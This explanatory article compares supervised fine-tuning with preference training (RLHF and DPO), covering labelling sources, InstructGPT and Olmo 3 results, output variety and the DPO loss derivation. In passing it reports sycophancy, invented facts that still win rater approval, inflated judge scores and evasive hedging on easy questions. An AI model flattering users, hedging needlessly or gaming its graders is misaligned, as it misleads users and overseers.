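# Why teams train language models on preferences, and how instruction-tuned answers differ from preferred ones

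## What does preference training add to an instruction-tuned model?

Preference training uses comparisons between answers to train a language model. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Developers usually run it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to respond to requests by imitating example answers.

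Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant, "Can I upgrade delivery while my order is being processed?" The shop has written in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, that customers may change delivery until the warehouse packs the order. The model could reply, "Thank you for reaching out! Delivery upgrades are generally possible during processing, provided the warehouse has not yet packed your order. To request one, please log in to your account, go to your order history, select the relevant order and review the available delivery options. Additional charges may apply. For questions about delivery times, you may also wish to contact the courier directly." Or it could reply, "Yes, until we pack it. Open the order, tap Change delivery and pay the difference." Both answers are correct and follow the instruction, but the shop wants the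 short one.

### From predicting text to answering requests

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a question as if the question were the start of a document. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave the largest base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Early GPT models failed more plainly. In an example reprinted in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French wrote an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

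Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts in the format and manner of example answers. Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue training the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), usually scoring it only on the tokens of the answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built OpenAI's InstructGPT. The Allen Institute for AI used about a million examples, most of them written by other models, for Tülu 3, an open model it released in 2024. In the strict sense, an instruction-tuned model is one that has had SFT but no preference training.

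Every SFT example is a text for the model to reproduce. If the shop wrote a thousand short replies and trained on them, the long delivery answer would never appear in the data. Preference training includes it as an answer to avoid. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a particular text, while preference training works on whole answers and includes negative feedback.

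### Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For the shop, the short delivery answer would be the chosen one. Real pairs are often rougher. In one that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, few doctors would endorse either answer. The user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer says that it can help "but may make you stink", and the rejected answer calls garlic possibly one of the best natural antibiotics.

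"Chosen" therefore means only better than the alternative, and both answers in a pair may be right or both wrong. Some documentation obscures this. In *Direct preference optimization*, a page for developers, OpenAI asks for "a correct and incorrect example response", which would exclude the delivery question. The page's description of the data format is more accurate, with an "ideal" answer and a "suboptimal" one.

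A preference label also doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give an example pair about the president of South Africa. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The chosen answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, says that political positions change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater presumably chose it because the name is right, but it is also more cautious and many times longer, and training on the pair rewards all of those differences at once. Only a large and varied set of pairs can separate them.

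The labels can come from several kinds of judge:

- **Hired raters.** Ouyang and colleagues took on about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money most comparisons got a single label. Large developers now buy such data from specialist vendors; Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000.
- **Staff.** An organisation can use its own annotators, who at least know its rules. Their time is the constraint.
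- **Users.** Chat products sometimes show two answers and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up button. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* names thumbs, pairwise choices and scores as possible signals. A thumb judges one answer on its own, so somebody still has to find it a partner.
- **LLM judges.** A language model does the comparing. Lambert estimates the cost at under a cent per judgement, against a dollar or more for a human one. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels are consistent and carry the same bias throughout.

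Developers can create preference pairs without comparing the answers. In OpenAI's tutorial *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a script has a model answer each customer question twice, once under an "outrageously friendly" system prompt and once under a prompt that demands terseness without empathy. The script always marks the friendly answer as preferred. This costs almost nothing, but the result can only be as good as the rule behind it. OpenAI presents the 500 pairs as an illustration and tells developers to collect better ones. Lee and Han (2025), in *Sentimatic*, observe that customer-support systems tend to rely on SFT because preference datasets are hard to scale.

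### How RLHF and DPO use the pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the preference pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs. They built the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a single number for each answer, then trained it on the pairs to give higher numbers to answers that raters would probably prefer. The instruction-tuned model then wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the instruction-tuned model towards answers with higher scores.

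The reward model predicts the raters' judgments, and it makes errors. Without a constraint, training will produce answers that score well but read badly. The procedure therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. A setting called beta (β) controls the penalty's strength.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs directly to adjust the model so that each chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly count for more. DPO needs much less compute and is much simpler to run because it has no reward model and the model does not have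 to write new answers during training.

RLHF scores answers the model writes during training, while DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. If other models wrote those answers, the pairs may correct faults this model doesn't have and miss the ones it does. Lambert therefore emphasizes on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained or, in looser usage, from a closely related model.

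### What "aligned" means here

Researchers write that these methods "align" a model, which overstates what the training does. Ouyang and colleagues qualify the term, explaining that they fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves. The raters were mainly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

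A model can fit such preferences and still be unsafe or dishonest. When a prompt told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it had become better at following instructions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories rather than questioning the premise. It did invent facts less often than GPT-3 in tasks such as summarisation, so preference data can make a model more honest, but only where raters notice and reward honesty. If the shop's labellers like a reassuring delivery date that the warehouse cannot meet, preference training will produce more such dates, and the model will be better aligned by this definition.

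### From summaries to present practice

Preference training of language models began with narrow tasks. Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 trained models on human comparisons, mostly of summaries. InstructGPT extended the approach to general requests in 2022, and OpenAI said it used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT, which it announced later that year. DPO followed in May 2023 but had little impact until the autumn, when the developers of open models such as Zephyr-Beta found that it needed a lower learning rate. Tülu 3 used a combination that has since become common: SFT, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. Recipes in 2026 vary more, and several developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end.

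This history makes the labels on released models misleading. By Lambert's account, preference training has been "table stakes" for a good release since late 2023, so a model with "instruct" in its name has very likely had it, as InstructGPT did. Some developers publish the intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute did with Tülu 3, where "SFT" and "DPO" appear in the model names. But a team that downloads an ordinary instruct model, or tunes one through a vendor's service, rarely starts with a model that has had only SFT. The word "base" can also mislead. In its tutorial, OpenAI calls GPT-4.1 mini a "base model", though it is a finished assistant that was already answering customers politely before the exercise began.

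If the shop's instruct model rambles, a lack of preference training is unlikely to be the cause. The vendor has already trained the model on its own raters' preferences, and that training may have caused the rambling.

### Length, tone and house rules

The shop could object that the long delivery answer is too long for a yes-or-no question, that its tone could belong to any retailer, and that it sends the customer to the courier, which we'll assume the shop forbids its staff to do. The last objection concerns house rules, which are an organisation's own requirements on voice, wording, permitted topics and commitments. OpenAI recommends DPO for tone and brand voice, and for compliance with legal and ethical standards.

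Comparisons capture some of these faults better than others. Any rater can see that an answer is long, but judgments of tone depend more on the rater, and raters cannot label for the rule about couriers if they have never read it. A rule that fits in one sentence may belong in the system prompt, where a team can change it in a minute without training the model.

Sources disagree about whether RLHF makes answers shorter or longer. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, says in its overview that RLHF pushes models towards answers that are more "concise, warm" and helpful. But in an appendix to the book, Lambert explains that RLHF tends to make models wordier because the average rater likes a longer answer, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy on a quick reading. In 2022, InstructGPT was already giving long, hedging replies to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this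 was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

The choice of comparison explains some of the contradiction. Nearly any trained assistant is concise next to a base model that cannot stop writing about 2006, but it may not be next to an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Lambert prints Tülu 3's answers to one question before and after DPO, and the later answer is longer and full of lists and headings, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO meant to control length. One prompt is weak evidence, and the shop's raters may not share the preferences of general-purpose raters. A shop that consistently marks the short answer as chosen gives the model the opposite signal. The shop would have to measure whether that signal is enough to overcome the model's existing length bias, and whether the shorter answers lose anything useful.

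## How do instruction-tuned outputs differ from the ones people prefer?

Researchers can find out what preference training changes by giving a model the same requests before and after it. OpenAI did roughly this for InstructGPT in 2022. The Allen Institute for AI has since published the intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can make the comparison themselves.

### InstructGPT against its supervised version

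Ouyang and colleagues showed raters several models' answers to the same prompts, which came from customers whose data was not used in training. They compared every model with their largest SFT model, which had 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answer to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time, but preferred the SFT answer for about one prompt in four.

A good prompt closed part of the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3, which had received neither kind of training. Raters chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Two of the researchers then each spent an hour competing to find text to put before the user's request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the winning text, GPT-3 won 29% of comparisons, up from 15%.

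OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT's raters favoured people whose rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. To check whether InstructGPT had learned only this group's taste, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors. These raters did not take the screening test or label any training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

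The instructions to raters also shaped the result. During training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, so InstructGPT won on somewhat different criteria from those it was trained on. OpenAI also warned raters against "overly long or rambling answers" and, for close calls, asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The online shop would ask nearly the same question, but OpenAI's raters had no shop rules to consult.

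The SFT model used for comparison was not the one from which RLHF started. It had been trained on sixteen passes through its example answers, while the starting model had been trained on only two, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. OpenAI also mixed such text into the RLHF stage, though this made little difference to what raters preferred. These choices may account for some of the 73.4%, but probably not much, since the researchers found that the exact starting model hardly affected the outcome.

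Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with models trained on public instruction data. They trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language-processing tasks as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

The plain SFT model also beat FLAN and T0, with far less training data, so preference training can't be the only reason they lost. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model trained on the wrong kind of examples may need better examples before it needs preference training.

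### Faults the raters flagged

Raters also recorded specific faults in each answer. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, respected explicit limits such as a two-paragraph maximum, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. When a task required it to use only the information in the prompt, it invented facts in 21% of answers, while GPT-3 did so in 41%. Other faults, such as violent content, were too rare to compare reliably.

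These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF, because GPT-3 had been through neither. The SFT models invented facts less often than InstructGPT, but raters still preferred InstructGPT. A shop that cares more about accurate delivery terms than about pleasing answers would have to check for invented facts separately, since a model can have a higher win rate and still invent more of them.

Ouyang and colleagues scored the SFT and RLHF models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. By automatic scoring, 52% of the largest SFT model's answers were true, but only 27% were both true and informative, so about half of its true answers were uninformative. Of the answers from InstructGPT, the RLHF model of the same size, 71% were true and 69% were both true and informative.

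InstructGPT nevertheless has a reputation for hedging. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. It then listed the cannonball's size, weight and density and the pumpkin's material as factors before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often the weakness occurs. InstructGPT could apparently give an evasive answer to an easy question and still give fewer empty answers than the SFT model across a large test.

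It also struggled with requests that had several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Explicit constraints were common, appearing in about a quarter of the prompts used to collect comparisons.

The raters' preferences didn't track safety closely either. When models had to continue sentences that were often offensive, the SFT model produced the least toxic text, but raters liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the sentences worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many were very short or broken. A model can score well on tests of both toxicity and truthfulness by writing almost nothing.

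RLHF also weakened some skills that raters weren't judging. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the largest SFT model scored 65.9 when the prompt included worked examples, while the version with RLHF alone scored 52.0. Mixing GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage raised the score to 69.9, so the final InstructGPT models used that mixture.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because models and data have changed a great deal since. A more recent example is Olmo 3 Instruct, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* as a model for everyday requests. It answers without writing out its reasoning first, and its developers wanted to avoid "excessive verbosity". The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both went through the same three training stages as Tülu 3, with DPO as the second.

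The scores before and after DPO look like this:

| Test and model size | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| IFEval, 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| IFEval, 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| MATH, 7B | 65.1 | 79.6 |

In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares the tested model's answer to a fairly simple request with a fixed reference model's answer and picks the better one. The score, called a length-controlled win rate, is the percentage of comparisons the model wins after a statistical correction removes the estimated effect of answer length. The 7B model's score doubled. The correction makes it unlikely that longer answers alone explain the rise, and the developers had also adjusted the preference data to encourage concise answers.

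IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. DPO barely changed these scores. The judge's increasing preference for Olmo 3's answers therefore had little to do with how well they followed explicit limits, which SFT had already taught about as well as DPO would. If the shop's complaint is that the model ignores a stated limit of 40 words, general preference training is unlikely to fix it, judging by these results. Complaints about poor judgment or bad wording are closer to what DPO changed.

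The 7B model gained 14.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite final answers. A change in tone doesn't make a wrong answer correct, so the gain is hard to reconcile with the old criticism, which Lambert recounts, that RLHF amounts to "just style transfer".

The origin of the pairs may explain a good part of the gain. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Instruct model trained on about 260,000 pairs. Many came from delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and a GPT model judged others. A stronger model's solution to a maths problem differs from a weaker model's in substance as well as style. DPO on such pairs can therefore teach some competence as well as preferences, so the scores in the table don't isolate the effect of human preference.

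The AlpacaEval gain needs the same caution for another reason. Olmo 3 was trained partly on one language model's judgments and then graded by another language model. If both models rate certain phrasing or structure highly, the score will rise even where human readers notice no improvement. Lambert makes a related complaint that many models in 2023 and 2024 gained enormously on AlpacaEval but much less on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and that few people went on to use them.

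A high chat score is also weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. In the comparison Ettinger and colleagues give for their 32B models, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scores 92.6 on MATH but only 26.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Qwen 2.5 32B scores lower on MATH, at 80.2, but much higher on AlpacaEval, at 81.9.

Other developers have found that DPO improves chat but weakens other skills. Lambert quotes Alibaba's 2023 report on its first Qwen models, in which DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He adds that the Olmo 3 developers faced a similar choice near the end of training, and released a version with higher maths, coding and reasoning scores instead of versions that did better with LLM judges. The rise on MATH came from a particular recipe and its data, so a team that runs DPO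 on a few thousand tone comparisons shouldn't expect the same gain.

### One question, answered twice

Lambert prints two Tülu 3 answers to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. For that one question, comparing the answers shows differences that a reader would notice but that scores don't show.

The SFT answer is a little under 300 words, in four plain paragraphs, and reads like a competent but unedited encyclopaedia entry. The DPO answer is about 550 words, most of them in two numbered lists and a bulleted one with bold headings.

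Lambert notes that most of the content is the same in both answers. The later answer usefully explains that a model can compare pairs of outcomes, learn from people which is better and infer a reward from that, all of which the earlier answer barely mentions. But this explanation is the fourth item in a list of five, and someone who wanted to know what RLHF means for chatbots could easily miss it. Which answer is better depends on whether the reader is skimming for headings or wants a quick explanation.

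Lambert uses "chattiness" for a set of habits that includes length, heavy formatting, bulleted lists and emojis. These habits don't always occur together. He attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models partly to their personality, which users found more fun, and describes the models as more succinct and clever than their rivals. Preference training can apparently produce long answers or short, lively ones, depending on what the data rewards.

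The evidence on warmth is thin, and Llama 3 is also about the best available here. Lambert reports a general impression of finished models, without measuring how warm they were before preference training. The InstructGPT raters came closer to measuring warmth when they judged whether answers suited a customer assistant, but they were judging whether the language was appropriate, and an appropriate answer can still be cold. Warmth also needs more care than formatting because it can become sycophancy, where a model flatters or agrees with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate.

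### Requests unlike the training data

The shop's customers will ask things that no training example covered. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested whether RLHF handles unfamiliar inputs better than SFT. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA to summarise text and follow instructions. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, compared each model's answer with a reference answer.

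For summaries, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. For instructions, they tested existing models on three sets of requests. One set resembled the training data, and another, AlpacaEval, came from a variety of public sources. The researchers generated the third themselves, and its requests combined several steps, often with each step building on the last. A shop might receive a similar request: "Cancel the lamp, send the rest to my office and tell me when it will arrive."

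RLHF beat SFT on every set, familiar or not. That doesn't establish that it generalises better, because a model that scores higher on familiar requests can lose as much performance on unfamiliar ones as its rival and still score higher. Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured how far each model's performance fell between familiar and unfamiliar requests. The fall was about the same for both models on summaries and on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate over SFT in direct comparisons on AlpacaEval rose by roughly 3.5 points. RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the requests with several steps.

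The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that RLHF generalises better, particularly as new inputs move further from the training data. But the discussion calls the results "mixed" after allowing for the head start. The advantage on difficult requests may well be real, although the evidence comes from one set of synthetic instructions and a small model from early 2023.

Kirk and colleagues also tested a third method, which helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of RLHF training. They had the SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to select the best. This method did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on instructions. The SFT model could evidently write better summaries than it usually did, and the reward model could identify them. Writing 16 answers to every customer's prompt would be expensive, which is one reason to train the preference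 into the model.

SFT may also have done worse in such comparisons because of its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's reputation for memorising to training sets that repeat the same prompt wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on new versions of the tasks. This weakens the assumption that an SFT model that fails on new wording needs a different kind of training. It doesn't overturn Kirk and colleagues' result, because the experiments covered two decision-making tasks and did not involve human preferences.

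### Less variety

Chatbots asked for several jokes often repeat the same few. Kirk and colleagues tested whether RLHF causes this repetition by sampling 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measuring how much the summaries differed in wording and in meaning. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries on both measures.

The researchers also compared summaries of different posts. The gap was smaller, but RLHF still produced more uniform text, which suggests that the model had drifted towards its own style. A measure of logical disagreement between answers showed no real difference. Early experiments with the instruction-following models also showed no meaningful difference. The researchers thought their measures might not suit long answers, and the RLHF models' longer answers made the comparison harder. The well-known claim that RLHF reduces variety therefore began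 with firm evidence about summaries but very little about general requests.

Karouzos and colleagues fill much of that gap with Olmo 3. They tested the 7B model at every stage of training on 15 kinds of task, including creative writing, contested questions and general instructions, and took 16 answers to each prompt. They measured variety mainly by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between answers. If the base model's variety is set at 100, Olmo 3 Instruct scored 62 after SFT, 39 after DPO and 34 after the final reinforcement learning. DPO removed more than a third of the variety that remained after SFT. Answer length did not explain the pattern.

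The same study also found that SFT can remove more variety than preference training does. Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and only another 4 points during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues point to the example answers. Two related teacher models wrote those for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A model that has already learned to answer in one way has little variety left for DPO to remove.

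The Instruct figures are complicated by the model's history. Its developers started its SFT from the Think version, after that version's own SFT, so variety had fallen to 38 and then recovered to 62 before DPO began. Nobody knows what the figures would have been if they had started from the base model. The drop during DPO doesn't depend on this history in the same way, but the size of the drop might.

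Studies attribute the loss of variety to different training stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), who found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, and Dang and colleagues (2025), who attributed the loss to SFT in reasoning tasks. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the model's choice of the next token from variety in complete answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. These results are compatible if the stage that appears to reduce variety most depends on the data and the measure.

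Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. In one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong answers. In maths, 57 to 64% remained. On IFEval, 83% remained, so most of the lost variety was in acceptable ways to follow an instruction. These figures compare the base model with finished models, so they don't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other training stages.

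The loss of variety is easy to overlook because the trained models' wording stayed at least as varied as the base model's, even as their answers became more similar in meaning. The effect was clearest in story writing. By the researchers' measure, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven distinct ones, and the finished Instruct model's to fewer than three. Yet an LLM judge preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

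This is mostly good for the shop, since customers who ask the same question about delivery should get the same answer. It becomes a problem when that answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers, a standard way to improve accuracy, but this made every model less accurate because the models' most common answers were often misconceptions. A shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions may also get similar text for a hundred different lamps.

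Changing the training or sampling settings doesn't seem to bring the variety back. Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version, expecting to preserve more of that version's variety, but both performance and variety fell. Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025), who found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, could not recover what training had removed. A team that needs varied output may do better to use its SFT model, as Kirk and colleagues suggest for story writing.

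### The differences a reader could observe

In the table below, "well supported" means that controlled comparisons largely agree, "mixed" means that measurements conflict or depend heavily on the training data, and "anecdotal" means that the only evidence is a few examples or developers' impressions.

| Feature | What happens after preference training | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Raters and LLM judges choose the answers more often than those of the SFT model | Ouyang and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues; Ettinger and colleagues | Well supported |
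| Directness | Some developers aim for it, but published examples go both ways | Ettinger and colleagues; Lambert | Anecdotal |
| Length | Answers tend to grow unless the data rewards brevity | Kirk and colleagues; Lambert | Mixed |
| Formatting | More lists, headings and bold type | Lambert, from one pair of answers | Anecdotal |
| Hedging | Fewer uninformative answers on TruthfulQA, but evasive replies to some easy questions | Ouyang and colleagues | Mixed |
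| Warmth | Some finished models strike users as more fun; no measurement against SFT | Lambert | Anecdotal |
| Keeping to constraints | Better than GPT-3 in 2022, but almost no change from SFT to DPO in Olmo 3 | Ouyang and colleagues; Ettinger and colleagues | Mixed |
| Invented facts | Fewer than GPT-3, but more than the SFT models | Ouyang and colleagues | Mixed |
| Variety | Repeated answers become more alike in meaning; the size of the loss depends on the SFT data | Kirk and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues | Well supported |

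## How does a preference comparison change the model?

A reviewer at the online shop reads the long answer about delivery upgrades and writes, "This reply is too long." DPO can't use that note directly because it needs a preference pair. It uses the pair to calculate a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce any given text.

### Turning the complaint into a pair

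The shop first needs a rule that two labellers would apply the same way, such as "If both answers are correct and complete, choose the shorter." Without the condition, labellers would choose a bare "Yes" over an answer that tells the customer where to tap.

The shop then needs two answers to the same question. Models pick each token partly at random, so the shop can ask its own model twice and get different answers. If the model always rambles, though, both will be too long. The shop could instead draw ten answers and keep the longest and shortest correct ones, or ask once normally and once with "Answer in 20 words or fewer" added. OpenAI's tutorial similarly used two system prompts to get friendly and terse answers.

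In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert describes a similar method for constraints that a program can check, such as starting every sentence of a poem about a goldfish with "g". A model writes one poem with the constraint in its prompt and one without, and training on the pair teaches it to obey the constraint. The training prompt has to include the constraint, whereas the shop would leave out its word limit because it wants short answers even when customers don't ask for them.

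Labellers often rate their preference on a scale. Lambert gives a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used eight points, which ruled out ties. Training usually uses only which answer was preferred, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Before labelling everything, the shop should give the same sample of pairs to at least two people. If they often disagree about whether an answer is complete, the rule needs another sentence. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. One unusual choice is enough to produce a disagreement, so two raters who each independently picked the more popular answer 84% of the time would agree on only 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Real pairs vary in difficulty, so some labels are close to random and others are nearly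 certain.

### Hired raters, customers and LLM judges

| Source of labels | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | A dollar or more per comparison; about half a million dollars for a small contract | Inconsistent choices, a taste for longer answers, no knowledge of house rules |
| Customers | Very little per label | Reacting to the news instead of the answer; rewarding agreement |
| LLM judge | Under a cent per comparison | The same bias in every label |

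Managing hired raters also takes time. In the small contract Lambert describes, the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer discards more of the early batches than of the later ones while both sides work out the instructions. He reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

Customers' labels are hard to interpret. A customer may give a correct answer a thumbs-down because the warehouse has already packed the order. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers with almost the same content, so his choice would have carried little information. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers at all, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

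LLM judges are cheap enough to label every pair, and many public datasets rely on them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five such datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including the GPT-4-labelled UltraFeedback, the reward model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label was wrong, although a second reward model gave similar results. The labels and the reward model agreed more often on the fifth dataset, which contained only code, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than clumsy wording.

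For this complaint, the shop can avoid much of the problem by using a program to count words. The labeller or judge then only has to decide whether both answers are correct and complete.

### The Bradley-Terry model of choice

A label records which answer won. To learn from it, training needs an assumption about how answers come to win, and most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, and makes the better-scoring answer more likely to win:

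P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is 2 points higher, its chance is 88%.

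Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, comparisons can therefore reveal only relative rewards.

The model also assumes that one scale can describe everybody's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that real comparisons may not come from hidden scores. If half the shop's labellers want brevity and half want warmth, the fitted rewards will describe an average that matches none of them.

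### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

RLHF fits a reward model by choosing r so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. It then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts and over the answers the model writes:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. All logarithms are natural. If training has made an answer more likely, log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) is positive and reduces the reward. The average of this log ratio over answers from the model in training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

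Reinforcement learning approaches the best model by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best model also has an exact formula. Suppose the penalised reward above were higher for one answer than for another. The model could then raise its average by moving a little probability from the lower answer to the higher one, which would also increase the higher answer's penalty. It can gain nothing more only when the penalised reward is the same for every answer to that prompt. If C(x) is this shared value, then for the best model:

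r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x)

Calculating C(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so C(x) cancels. Putting this expression for r into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the observed label without any separate reward model. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

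loss = −log σ(m)

m = β × (log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

The margin, m, measures how much more the model has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one since training began. To calculate it, a program runs both answers through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens.

### The update in numbers

When training on the delivery pair begins, with β set to 0.1, the model is identical to the reference model. Both log ratios and the margin m are therefore 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The strength of the push depends on the weight σ(−m), which starts at 0.5.

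Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15. The margin is then 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2. The table shows this case and three others.

| Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight on next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −5 | +15 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

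Each of these changes is a total over a whole answer, so the change per token is much smaller. The short answer has roughly 20 tokens, so a rise of 5 makes each token about 28% more likely on average. The long answer has roughly 75, so a fall of 15 makes each about 18% less likely. Together, those reductions make the exact long answer more than three million times less likely. The same weights also produce the model's answers to other questions, so training on many pairs like this one, about different subjects, should make its answers shorter in general.

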